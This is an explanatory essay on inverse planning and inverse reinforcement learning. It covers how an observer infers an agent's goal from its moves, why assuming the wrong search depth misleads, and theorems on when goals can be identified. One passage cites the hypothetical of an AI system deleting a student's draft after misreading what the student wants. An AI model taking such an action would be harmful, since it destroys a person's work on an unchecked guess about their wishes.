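# Inferring the goals of AI agents that search deeper than humans by inverse planning

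## Inverse planning, search depth and the observer's model of the agent

Inverse planning infers an agent's goal from its actions. The observer, who may be a person or a program, uses a model of how the agent turns goals into actions to work out which goal would have led it to act as it did. Cognitive scientists developed the method to explain how people interpret one another's behaviour, and people seldom plan more than a few steps ahead. Some AI agents search much further, and whether the method can still recover their goals depends largely on what the observer assumes about their search.

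In a 2019 chess game against Magnus Carlsen, Viswanathan Anand, playing black, pushed a pawn to d4. Stockfish, an engine far stronger than any human player, ranks a different pawn move, c4, higher. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) uses the position to illustrate the general difficulty that an engine's score shows which move it ranks first but doesn't explain the idea behind it. Studying the board isn't enough to find that idea, because a move's value lies in the continuations it opens or shuts off. Stockfish 18, the version used in the paper, evaluates millions of positions a second, far more than a spectator could retrace.

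A chess spectator knows that the engine is playing to win. Interpreting its moves is harder if it could have been set to play for either a win or a draw, and the spectator must infer which from the moves alone. A spectator who can calculate only four plies ahead (a ply is a single move by one player) may find a pawn push equally aimless under both hypotheses if its purpose emerges fifteen plies later.

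### From actions to a goal

The observer begins with a list of candidate goals and gives each one a prior probability, which expresses how plausible the goal seemed before the agent did anything. Next comes the planner model, the observer's assumption about how the agent gets from a goal to an action. For every candidate goal, the planner model yields a likelihood: the probability that an agent with this goal would have acted as the observed agent did. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the likelihoods:

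P(g | s₁, a₁, …, s_T, a_T) ∝ P(g) × P(a₁ | s₁, g) × … × P(a_T | s_T, g)

Here g is a candidate goal, P(g) is its prior probability, s₁ to s_T are the states the agent was in, a₁ to a_T are the actions it took there, and T is the number of actions observed. The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of the goal given the actions. The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; the observer computes the right-hand side for each candidate and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that each choice depends only on the current state and a goal that stays fixed.

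Most work in the field fills in the likelihood with the Boltzmann formula, P(a | s, g) ∝ exp(β Q_g(s, a)). Written out in full, it is:

P(a | s, g) = exp(β Q_g(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q_g(s, b))

Q_g(s, a) is the value, to an agent with goal g, of taking action a in state s, including whatever it can expect to gain afterwards. The function exp raises the number e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets. The sum in the denominator runs over every action b available in s. The parameter β sets how consistently the agent picks good actions. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it takes the best action almost every time. An agent that fits this description is noisily rational: it makes mistakes, but costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. (Where Q stands for a cost, as it does for Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, the formula carries a minus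 sign.)

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the chess program that plays either for a win or for a draw must choose between a sharp move and a quiet one. If it plays to win, the sharp move has value 2 and the quiet one value 1; if it plays for a draw, the values are 0 and 1. With β = 1, the probability of the sharp move is about 0.73 under the first goal and 0.27 under the second. After seeing the program play the sharp move, an observer who began with even odds puts 73% on "win", and a second choice of the same kind would raise that to 88%. An observer who began with 90% on "draw" would put only 23% on "win" after the first move.

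β affects how much a strange action counts as evidence. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, point out that a high β fits efficient behaviour very well and erratic behaviour very badly, while a low β fits almost all behaviour, but only moderately well. An observer who assumes a low β can therefore dismiss a baffling move as noise. This is fairly safe if the agent made a mistake, but it discards evidence if the move was the first step of a long plan.

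### Where the method came from

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum present inverse planning as a theory of how people understand action. They compare it with vision, which researchers often describe as "inverse graphics" because graphics computes an image from a scene and vision infers the scene from the image. Similarly, planning computes actions from a goal, and an observer infers the goal from the actions. The theory rests on an older assumption that the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the principle of rationality, the expectation that agents will choose efficient means to their ends, given what they believe.

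Baker and colleagues made the principle computable by describing the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model that lists the possible states, the actions available in each, the states those actions lead to, and the rewards or penalties. Their agents incur a small penalty for each step until they reach the goal, so a rational agent takes a short route. The problem remains ill-posed because many goals can explain the same few steps. In their opening example, a woman walking down a street stops, turns and runs the other way. She may be moving erratically towards a single destination, have changed her mind, or have just finished an errand. Baker and colleagues represent each explanation with a different prior over goals, so an observer whose prior excludes errands will never infer one.

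Computer scientists developed a similar approach through plan recognition, the task of identifying an agent's plan from part of its behaviour. Early systems compared the observed actions with a library of known plans. In 2009 Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner replaced the library with a planner, as the survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) describes. Their observer computes the optimal plans for each candidate goal and keeps the goals for which at least one of these plans fits the observed actions. A year later they added probabilities. *Imagination-Augmented Deep Learning for Goal Recognition* (2020) explains that this version calculates the extra cost of the observed actions compared with the best plan for a goal, then converts the difference into a likelihood with a Boltzmann distribution. A large detour therefore makes a goal improbable but doesn't rule it out.

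In machine learning, inverse planning is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). The observer infers a reward function, which represents what the agent wants by assigning a number to each state or action. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave early algorithms for this task and identified its main difficulty, which is that many reward functions would make any given behaviour optimal. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) addressed this by computing a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single answer. Its likelihood is again the Boltzmann formula, with α in place of β and Q computed for an agent that plans optimally.

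The three lines of work share most of their mathematics but differ in how much detail they include about the planner. Classic IRL treats the agent as an optimiser, perhaps a noisy one, and uses the reward to explain everything else about its behaviour. Inverse planning can also model the agent's limits. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) goes further and treats planning depth as an unknown to estimate, separate from the reward.

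### Depth, discount, budget and evaluation

Two agents can have the same goal and still act differently because they plan differently. Four properties of a planner matter here, and the literature does not always keep them apart. Three of them appear in the calculation by which a planner with limited lookahead arrives at Q. For a fixed goal, and for actions with certain outcomes, it runs:

Q(s, a; d) = r(s, a) + γ V(s′; d − 1)

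V(s; 0) = h(s), and for larger d, V(s; d) is the highest Q(s, b; d) among the available actions b

The immediate reward is r(s, a), and s′ is the state that follows. The planning depth d is the number of steps the agent looks ahead. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of a reward with each step of delay. The evaluation function h estimates how good a state is where the search stops. In a two-player game, the agent takes the lowest value instead of the highest on the opponent's turns, since it expects the opponent to choose the move that is worst for the agent. The fourth property, the search budget, is the amount of computation the agent uses, such as the number of positions it examines. It does not appear in the formula but limits how much of the calculation the agent can complete.

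#### Planning depth and the discount factor

Search depth limits what an agent can foresee, while discounting determines how much it cares about what it foresees, but the two can produce the same behaviour. Suppose an agent must choose between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 10 in ten steps. An agent with perfect foresight and a discount factor of 0.7 values the later reward at 10 × 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.28, so it takes the 1. A perfectly patient agent that looks only five steps ahead also takes the 1, provided its evaluation function does not reflect the later reward. An observer could not tell from this choice alone whether the agent was impatient or short-sighted. If the later reward were 1,000, the observer could tell, because the impatient agent would value it at about 28 and wait, while the short-sighted agent would still take the 1.

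The term "planning horizon" can refer to discounting rather than search depth. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) use it this way in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, which studies agents that share one reward function but have different discount factors. More fundamentally, an observer can mistake poor foresight for impatience, even when the agent's lookahead has no sharp cut-off. In *Myopia and Discounting*, Gabaix and Laibson (2017) analyse agents that are perfectly patient but can only simulate the future with noise. Such agents sensibly give less weight to noisier forecasts, so on average they behave as if they discounted. If the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay t, the apparent discount factor is 1/(1 + αt), where the constant α determines how quickly it falls with delay.

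#### The search budget

If an agent examined every line of play, its compute budget would determine how deep it could search. With 30 legal moves at each turn, a complete search to eight plies covers 30⁸ positions, about 656 billion. According to the Stockfish project's FAQ, even a program that evaluates millions of positions a second can in practice search exhaustively only to depth 8, perhaps 10.

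Real engines search deeper by being selective. They cut off most branches early, search doubtful ones less deeply and extend forcing lines such as checks. According to the same FAQ, the older Stockfish 15.1 searches only about 1.5 moves per ply on average at high depths. At that rate, a search to depth 50 visits 1.5⁵⁰ positions, or roughly 640 million, about a thousandth of what the exhaustive search needs to reach depth 8.

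Because Stockfish searches selectively, "depth 50" does not mean that it has seen everything within 50 plies. It can miss a short checkmate that a plain search would have found at a lower depth. Stockfish's *General terms*, a glossary for users, warns that the reported depth has "no simple connection" to the depth actually searched. Two engines with equal budgets can examine quite different parts of the tree, so an observer who knows the budget, or even the nominal depth, still does not know what the agent foresaw.

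#### The evaluation function

Since almost no search reaches the end of the game, the agent must estimate how good the positions are where its search stops. Older versions of Stockfish did this by adding up hand-written terms for material, pawn structure, king safety and other features. Current versions use a neural network. Switching between these methods can change the move Stockfish chooses, even when the depth, budget and goal of winning stay the same.

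An observer can easily mistake the evaluation function for the goal. An engine that counts a queen as nine pawns will usually guard its queen, and an observer who doesn't know chess might conclude that keeping the queen is one of the engine's goals. Deeper search can expose the difference, because an engine that finds a forced checkmate will give up its queen to get it. The less an agent searches, the more its behaviour reflects its evaluation function, and the harder it is to distinguish that function from the goal by watching the agent.

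### Who is watching

Human observers are limited too, because they can't plan far ahead. Baker and colleagues leave open how people perform inverse planning. People may apply a general theory of how rational agents behave, or they may simulate the agent by using their own planning process with a different goal. The difference matters when the agent searches deeper than the observer. Someone who relies only on simulation cannot model the agent as planning further ahead than they can themselves. Someone with a theory can correctly believe that the engine searches thirty plies ahead, but they can't work out from that belief alone which goal would make c4 the best move at that depth. Without knowing this, they don't have the likelihood they need to apply Bayes' rule.

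A program can do better by explicitly modelling the agent as a bounded searcher. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) built such an observer in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*. In their model, the agent draws a random search budget, which is the maximum number of states it can explore. It then looks for a route to its goal with a noisy version of A*, a standard search algorithm that uses an estimate of the remaining distance to decide where to look next. When the budget runs out, the agent follows the partial plan it has found, and it plans again when that plan ends or something unexpected happens. The observer keeps hypotheses that each consist of a goal and a partial plan, and gives more weight to those that match what the agent does next.

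The design captures mistakes that Boltzmann noise misses. In one illustration, the agent wants a gem behind locked doors and spends its only key on the nearest door, without realising that it needed to collect two other keys first. A search that stopped too early explains that error better than a random slip does. In its usual setting, the model makes very large search budgets exponentially unlikely. That is reasonable for people, but anyone who applied the model to a chess engine would have to change it.

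The observer would also need enough computing power to repeat the agent's search for every goal it compares. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues estimate in the 2024 paper that exact inference takes computation on the order of G × B × T, where G is the number of candidate goals, B the agent's search budget at each step and T the number of steps. With ten goals and forty moves, the observer needs about 40,000 position evaluations for an agent that examines 100 positions per move, and 40 billion for one that examines 100 million. Sampling only a few promising goals reduces the computation but may leave out the true one.

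Even a program with as much computing power as the agent needs as long as the agent took to reproduce its search for one goal, and ten times as long to compare ten goals. That may be acceptable when someone is reviewing a finished game, but too slow when they must decide whether to interrupt the agent's next move. The program also needs an accurate model of the agent's planner, which computing power alone does not provide. If it uses the wrong evaluation function or discount factor, it will simulate a different agent, even if it searches just as deeply.

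The observer's own lookahead and the depth it attributes to the agent are separate quantities. A chess coach sees much further ahead than a beginner, but reads the beginner's moves correctly by assuming a shallow search. With strong AI agents, the risk is that the observer assumes too little depth and mistakes a far-sighted action for evidence of a goal the agent does not have. The observer may use too shallow a model because it underestimates the agent's depth, or because it knows the true depth but lacks the computing power to simulate it. Both cases give the same likelihoods and, through Bayes' rule, the same wrong posterior, but better information about the agent would help only in the first.

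## What goes wrong when the observer assumes the wrong depth

A small invented example shows how badly an observer can misjudge an agent's goals by assuming the wrong search depth. An agent stands at a fork. The left path pays 1 coin immediately and nothing afterwards. The right path pays nothing on the first two steps and 5 coins on the third. A guard stands on the left.

The observer considers two goals and gives each a prior of 0.5. Under goal A, the agent wants coins. Under goal B, it wants only to avoid the guard, so going right is worth 1 and going left is worth 0, however far ahead it looks. There is no discounting, β is 2, and the agent assigns zero value to anything beyond its search depth. The agent actually wants coins, looks three steps ahead, and goes right.

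An observer who assumes a depth of 1 expects a coin-seeker to see 1 coin on the left and none on the right. Under the Boltzmann formula, such an agent goes right with probability 1/(1 + e²), or 0.119, while a guard-avoider goes right with probability 0.881. Since the priors are equal, the posterior for coins after a move right is 0.119/(0.119 + 0.881), or 0.119.

An observer who assumes a depth of 3 compares 5 coins with 1. A coin-seeker would go right with probability 0.9997, so the posterior for coins is 0.9997/(0.9997 + 0.881), or 0.532. This observer rightly learns very little, because both goals favour the right-hand path.

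| Goal and assumed depth | Goes right at the fork | Goes left at the fork | Goes left if the right path pays nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins, depth 1 | 0.119 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Coins, depth 3 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.881 |
| Avoid the guard, either depth | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.119 |

Suppose the agent meets the same fork twice more and goes right each time. The posterior for coins falls to 0.0025 if the observer assumes depth 1 and rises to 0.594 if the observer assumes depth 3. The shallow observer is now almost certain of the wrong goal, while the observer with the right depth is still unsure.

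The last column of the table shows a diagnostic state, where the two goals favour different actions at the agent's real depth. The coin and the guard are still on the left, but the right path no longer leads to anything. The agent goes left. The posterior for coins jumps to 0.915 for the depth-3 observer but reaches only 0.018 for the shallow observer, who had wrongly treated the first fork as diagnostic and so counted three earlier observations as evidence of guard-avoidance.

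### Why more data can make it worse

An agent's random slips tend to cancel out over a long record, but an error in the assumed depth pushes the observer the same way every time the agent meets the same kind of situation. For the depth-1 observer, each right turn multiplies the odds on coins by e⁻², or about 0.135, so after n right turns the odds are e⁻²ⁿ. A longer record removes the uncertainty that comes from having seen too little, but it also makes the observer more confident in whatever the wrong model implies.

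When the observer assumes the correct depth, each right turn multiplies the odds on coins by 1.135, so it would take 24 right turns to bring the posterior above 0.95. The single choice at the diagnostic fork multiplies the odds by 7.39, almost as much as sixteen right turns.

The shallow observer's conclusion therefore depends on the mix of situations. If the agent behaves exactly as the depth-3 model predicts, including its slips, the observer's odds drift towards coins only if diagnostic forks make up more than about 57% of the record. Below that share, the observer grows steadily more certain that the agent is avoiding the guard.

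The right turns would not alert the observer to the problem, because the guard-avoidance hypothesis gave each of them a probability of 0.881, which looks like a good fit. Steinhardt and Evans describe a similar case in a post on the AI Alignment Forum. Someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the actions correctly. A model that includes the real goal could predict all of them, but small errors elsewhere in it might bring its accuracy below 99%. A method that selects for predictive accuracy would then choose the wrong goal.

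The depth-1 observer would have done better to ignore the agent and keep the even prior, as measured by log loss. This common measure is the negative logarithm of the probability that an observer gives to the true answer, so lower is better. The even prior has a log loss of 0.69. After three right turns, the depth-3 observer's log loss is 0.52 and the depth-1 observer's is 6.0. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated several kinds of biased agent, including short-sighted ones, and also found that an observer who treated a systematically biased agent as merely noisy could make inferences worse than the prior.

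Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), however, found that giving the observer the wrong discount factor caused little error in the inferred reward when predicted behaviour stayed close to actual behaviour. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, they simulated agents choosing between a nearby waypoint worth 1 and a more valuable goal further away. The error grew gradually as the gap between predicted and actual behaviour widened.

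Assuming the wrong depth does more damage in the fork because planning depth changes in whole steps, and a single step can reverse a preference. Moving from depth 2 to depth 3 raises a coin-seeker's probability of going right from 0.119 to 0.9997. Moving from depth 3 to depth 30 changes nothing because there is nothing more to find. How many plies an observer is off by is therefore a poor guide to the damage, which depends on whether the missing plies contain something that changes the agent's choice.

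Assuming too short a horizon can even help when expert data are scarce. According to *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a horizon shorter than the expert's own can then produce a reward function that generalises better to unseen states. The shorter horizon probably helps because it leaves less room for overfitting. This is useful for someone fitting a flexible reward function to a handful of demonstrations, but it offers little to an observer choosing between two goals, one of which makes sense only at the longer horizon.

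### Means, sacrifices and mistakes

The depth-1 observer at the fork mistakes a means for an end. The agent goes right because of where the path leads, but the observer can't see that far, so it looks for something attractive about going right in itself and settles on the guard. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives an everyday example. A graduate student starts a paper a month early, works late into the night and still misses the deadline because they underestimated how long it would take. An observer who assumes that the student overvalues short-term rewards might conclude that the student enjoys the late nights. Shah and colleagues add that nobody would want an AI system to delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

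Infants appear to make a similar error about actions they can't yet plan themselves. In *Shifting goals*, researchers trained ten-month-olds to use a cane to get an out-of-reach toy, then had them watch someone else do it. These infants looked longer when the person's goal changed than when only the cane changed, which suggests they understood the action as directed at the toy. Infants who had no training, or who had only watched, showed no consistent pattern.

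The agent also gives up the coin on the left when it turns right, and the shallow observer takes this for indifference to coins. The two misreadings arise together but can lead to different decisions. Someone who believes the agent avoids guards may post more of them, while someone who believes it doesn't care about coins may leave the coins unprotected.

An observer can also mistake delay for indifference. In a simulation by Steinhardt and Evans, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last one. The first observer assumes that she plans optimally apart from random noise. An optimal planner would do a worthwhile task immediately, so after six days of waiting the observer is very confident that Alice doesn't consider the task worth the effort. When she finally does it, the observer attributes the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate returns roughly to where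 it began. A second observer, which allows that Alice may give too much weight to immediate costs, never becomes confident that she doesn't care. The error here is in the opposite direction, because the first observer assumes that Alice plans better than she can.

At the fork, an observer who assumes too much depth treats the agent's mistake as evidence of a different goal. Suppose a coin-seeker that looks only one step ahead goes left and takes the single coin. An observer who assumes a depth of 3 thinks a coin-seeker would do this with probability 0.0003 and a guard-avoider with probability 0.119, so the posterior for coins drops to 0.003. One action misleads the observer almost as much as three did in the opposite case. This time, though, the observer has some warning, because the action had a probability of at most 12% under either goal.

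Chan and colleagues illustrate the same error with a grid that has one reward near the bottom and another near the top. A simulated person who plans at most four steps ahead finds only the bottom one and heads for it. An observer who assumes noisy rationality concludes that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one, although the person never compared them.

An observer wary of underestimating a strong AI agent can also misjudge its goal. If a chess engine's selective search misses a short checkmate, someone who assumes that the engine searches every line within its nominal depth might conclude that it wasn't trying to win.

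### Why noise is a poor substitute for depth

An observer who doubts the planner model might hedge by assuming a noisier agent. Lowering β from 2 to 0.2 reduces the first error. After three right turns, the depth-1 observer's posterior for coins is 0.354 instead of 0.0025.

The extra noise also weakens good evidence. When the agent goes left at the diagnostic fork, the posterior rises only to 0.401, because the choice now multiplies the odds by 1.22 instead of 7.39. The noise slows the error by a factor of ten but does not correct its direction, so after thirty right turns the cautious observer reaches the same 0.0025 that the original observer reached after three.

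Modeling the agent as noisy can't correct the inference, because noise flattens the agent's preferences without changing their order. At depth 1 the left path is better for a coin-seeker, so the Boltzmann formula never gives the right path a probability above one half, whatever the value of β. Three right turns in a row therefore have a probability of at most 0.125, whereas a coin-seeker that looks three steps ahead makes them with a probability of 0.999. Estimating β from the data wouldn't help. A guard-avoider with β = 2 makes the same three turns with a probability of 0.683, so the observer would still have no reason to prefer a noisy coin-seeker.

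Limited search also produces a different pattern of mistakes from random noise. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) describes an agent in a maze that prefers an orange star to a blue one when both are easy to find. When the route to the orange star is harder to work out, but not longer, the agent goes for the blue star. A Boltzmann agent would treat the two mazes alike, because its choices depend on the true value of each option, not on how much search it takes to find that value. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) makes the more general point that an agent that fits the Boltzmann model perfectly would have to estimate the value of every action perfectly, which an agent with bounded rationality can't do.

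Getting the depth right therefore matters more than getting β right. An observer with the right depth but the wrong β will usually be too confident or not confident enough, but will still rank the agent's options correctly. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports a similar contrast between β and the discount factor, where only errors in the discount factor lead to a seriously wrong reward.

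### Inferring depth and goal together

A better hedge is to treat depth as a second unknown. Suppose the observer at the fork considers depths of 1 and 3 equally likely, whichever goal the agent has. The observer now has four hypotheses, each with a prior of 0.25, and multiplies the likelihoods for each as before.

The agent turns right three times and then left at the diagnostic fork. The likelihood of these four choices is 0.0015 for a coin-seeker at depth 1, 0.880 for a coin-seeker at depth 3, and 0.081 for a guard-avoider at either depth. Dividing by the sum of the four likelihoods gives a posterior of 0.844 for coins and 0.921 for depth 3.

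| Choices observed | Coins, if the observer assumes depth 1 | Coins, if the observer assumes depth 3 | Coins, if the observer infers depth | Depth 3, if the observer infers depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Three right turns | 0.0025 | 0.594 | 0.423 | 0.711 |
| The same, then left at the diagnostic fork | 0.018 | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.921 |

After the right turns alone, this observer leans slightly towards the wrong goal but remains unsure. The diagnostic choice then settles both the goal and the depth, because only a coin-seeker with enough foresight would have gone right before and left now. The observer's final confidence in the correct goal is 0.844, slightly below the 0.915 it would have if it knew the depth in advance, but far above the 0.018 it would have if it assumed the wrong depth.

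These choices give only a rough estimate of depth. Even if the observer had considered other depths, the choices could not have separated depth 2 from depth 1, or depth 30 from depth 3. They also could not have distinguished a deep search from a good evaluation function. An agent that looks one step ahead but has learned to value the start of the right path at 5 coins would behave exactly like the depth-3 coin-seeker. The observer can therefore infer how much of the future influences the agent's choices, but not whether that influence comes from search or from learned values.

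Economists have long faced a version of this problem when they try to recover people's payoffs and discount factors from the same choices. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) cites results from 1994 and 2002 showing that choices alone can't separate the two without further assumptions. A common remedy is to look for cases in which later payoffs change while immediate ones stay the same. The diagnostic fork is such a case, since it differs from the first fork only in the missing 5 coins. But Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, showed that such a comparison narrows the discount factor to a finite set, which may contain more than one value. Watching several agents can narrow the set further. When Yao and colleagues simulated more than two experts with the same reward function and different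 discount factors, only a small set of discount factors could account for all of them.

Joint inference also depends on which planning flaws the observer allows for. If the observer allows any planner, then for every reward there is some planner that would produce the observed behaviour. A limited set of planners can give sensible results even when the actions seem to point to a different preference. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) considered someone who eats at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. When their model allowed for temptation by nearby options, it gave a probability of 0.59 that the person really preferred the café. Without temptation, the model inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise.

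The observer may also need to let depth vary from one decision to the next. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, fitted a single reward function together with a set of policies that look different distances ahead, then estimated which mixture of those policies people used in each state. Their method correctly predicted the next action of people crossing a simulated road 64.7% of the time, compared with 54.9% for a standard method that sets no limit on how far ahead people look. In a simulated driving task, the figures were 71.8% and 62.9%. These results show that variable depth helps to predict behaviour, but they don't show that it leads to the right goal, because the participants' true rewards are unknown. The recovered reward function was consistent with the one from the standard method.

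An observer can benefit from modeling an agent's limited depth without knowing it exactly. In many of Chan and colleagues' simulations, an observer who knew that the agent was short-sighted but assumed the wrong horizon still did much better than one who assumed only noise. Even an observer who mistook a short horizon for heavy discounting did better.

Even an observer who knows the agent's exact planning depth may learn little from its behaviour. Chan and colleagues simulated drivers merging into traffic under four possible reward functions, and gave the observer the correct planning horizon each time. Drivers who planned three steps ahead behaved differently depending on their reward, and the observer's log loss was 0.690. The loss rose to 0.824 with five steps and 1.383 with seven. Guessing among the four reward functions would give almost exactly the same loss as the seven-step case,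 because drivers who planned that far ahead merged in much the same way whatever their reward.

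## What theorems say about recovering goals when the planner is unknown

Observing an agent for longer helps only if its actions contain the information needed to identify its goal. To test whether they do, theorists assume that the observer has unlimited data and so knows what the agent would do in every state. If several goals still fit, the goal is not identifiable from behavior, and more observation will not help. How many goals fit depends on what the observer already knows about the planner.

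### Every goal fits some planner

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model an agent's behaviour using a planner p, which is any rule that takes a reward function R and returns a policy π specifying what the agent does in each state. The agent's foresight, biases and mistakes are all part of p. The observer knows π and the environment perfectly but starts out knowing nothing about p, and has to infer both p and R. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the behaviour if p(R) = π.

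Their first theorem is that, without limits on the planner, the observer can't exclude any reward function, because a planner that ignores the reward and always returns the observed policy π is compatible with all of them. Someone who acts on a guess about the agent's reward therefore risks a large loss. Whatever policy they follow, some reward function that fits the evidence would make their loss at least half of the worst possible.

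Some planners are more plausible than others, but preferring simpler planner-reward pairs does little to rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. Applying the planner p to the reward R in any compatible pair yields the policy π, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. But a programmer who has the policy can construct three absurd pairs from it with a few extra lines of code, so all three are close to the minimum complexity.

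| Pair | Reward function | Planner | How rational the agent looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Returns the observed policy whatever the reward | Perfectly rational, as it has nothing to lose |
| Greedy | 1 for whatever the agent does in each state, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Perfectly rational |
| Anti-greedy | −1 for whatever the agent does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | As irrational as possible |

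The greedy pair is the limiting case of an observer that assumes a depth of 1. With one step of lookahead and no evaluation function, the value of an action is just its immediate reward, so an observer free to choose any reward function can explain every action by assuming that the agent finds it rewarding in itself. The depth-1 observer at the fork had only two goals to choose from and chose the guard. With any reward function available, it could have assigned reward to turning right at one fork and left at the other, and its predictions would have been perfect. Watching the agent in more situations only adds to the list of rewarded actions, which is why Armstrong and Mindermann hold that more environments don't solve the problem.

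Simplicity also cannot determine the sign of the goal. For every planner and reward (p, R) there is a pair (−p, −R), in which the planner pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives. The two negations cancel, so the behaviour is the same, and adding them barely lengthens the program. Behaviour and simplicity therefore cannot distinguish a chess engine that looks for the best way to win from one whose goal is to lose and that always picks the worst move for losing.

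Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd pairs are among the simplest, at least in any reasonable programming language. Their claim that the true pair is more complex is a conjecture, supported only by informal arguments. They argue that a realistic account of a person has to specify how strongly each bias acts, for example why an irrelevant number shifts what someone will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that judgments about what counts as rational differ between cultures, and that the order of the questions can change how people judge their own values.

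These reasons are weaker for a chess engine, whose search and goal already form a fairly short program. Even then, the true pair is only about as short as the greedy pair, which can compute its rewards by running the engine and assigning 1 to whichever move it outputs. This takes hardly any more code than the engine itself.

### What the observer can learn from the code

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. The observer can't get these from observation alone. They think people share such assumptions, since people often agree about what someone else wants. They also hope that a few modest assumptions, combined with enough data, will be sufficient.

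Developers can often read an AI agent's program, which gives them information they don't have about people. The code of a conventional chess engine, for example, shows how it searches and scores positions. This rules out the indifferent planner, because the engine's choice depends on the scores, and the greedy planner, because the engine searches past the next move. The code also shows whether the engine looks for a high score or a low one, which settles the sign of the reward.

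How much this helps depends on whether the planner and the goal are separate parts of the program. In a chess engine, they are only partly separate. A line that values a queen at nine pawns could express either a goal or an estimate of winning chances. The observer can tell which from the lines that assign values to checkmate and to a draw, but has then read the goal from the code and hardly needs to infer it. With an agent built on a trained neural network, the readable code mostly describes arithmetic, and any planning the network does depends on its learned weights, so knowing the architecture is not enough to know p.

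If the search budget is adjustable, we can make a weaker assumption, that the goal stays the same while the planner changes. A greedy planner doesn't search, so if the agent's moves change with its budget, the greedy pair needs a new reward function for every setting, which violates the assumption. The reversed pair (−p, −R) remains possible because its moves would change in the same way as the agent's.

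### When the planner model is nearly right

Even an observer with a correct model of the planner can't recover the reward exactly. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents the standard result that, when a noisily rational agent's environment and discount factor γ are known, its behaviour determines the reward only up to a "potential", a function Φ that assigns a number to each state. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′ doesn't change how the agent acts.

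Suppose γ is 0.9 and one room has a potential of 1,000, while every other state has 0. The agent gains 900 on entering the room and loses 1,000 on leaving it. If it leaves one step later, the loss is 900 when discounted to the moment of entry, so the gain and the loss cancel and the agent behaves as if neither existed.

This ambiguity is harmless if the observer has the right discount factor. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) proves that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only in three ways. One may be a positive multiple of the other, they may differ by a potential, or they may divide an action's reward differently among its possible outcomes without changing its average.

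Suppose the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.9 but the agent's is really 0.99. The loss on leaving the room is worth 990 at the moment of entry, so the combination is a penalty of 90 for going in. Under the observer's model, the reward functions with and without this penalty are equivalent, so no behaviour could be evidence for one over the other. With a potential of a million, the penalty becomes 90,000 and could outweigh anything the agent really wants.

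Skalse and Abate define what it means for an observer's planner model f to be robust to the agent's true planner g. With unlimited data, an observer who assumes f settles on a reward R₁ for which f would produce the behaviour that g produced from the true reward R₂. The model f is robust to g if f(R₁) = g(R₂) always implies that R₁ and R₂ are equivalent, which can mean that they have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies alike. The definition also requires that f and g differ, that f can produce any behaviour that g can, and that an observer using f would infer a reward equivalent to the true one if f were correct.

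By this definition, none of the standard planner models is robust to a wrong discount factor in any environment where actions affect what happens next. They also aren't robust to errors in the environment's dynamics, meaning the probability that each action leads to each state. In 2023 Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would still give a nearly correct set of optimal policies, and left the question for later work.

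Skalse and Abate's 2024 sensitivity paper gives a less reassuring answer than their earlier work. It replaces equivalence with a distance between reward functions that runs from 0 to 1 and equals 0 only when both rank all policies the same way. A planner model is robust if the inferred reward always lies within a chosen distance ε of the true one. Skalse and Abate prove that if a model is unaffected by potential shaping, as the standard ones are, even a slight error in the assumed discount factor rules out a guarantee for any ε below 0.5. They consider 0.5 a very large distance.

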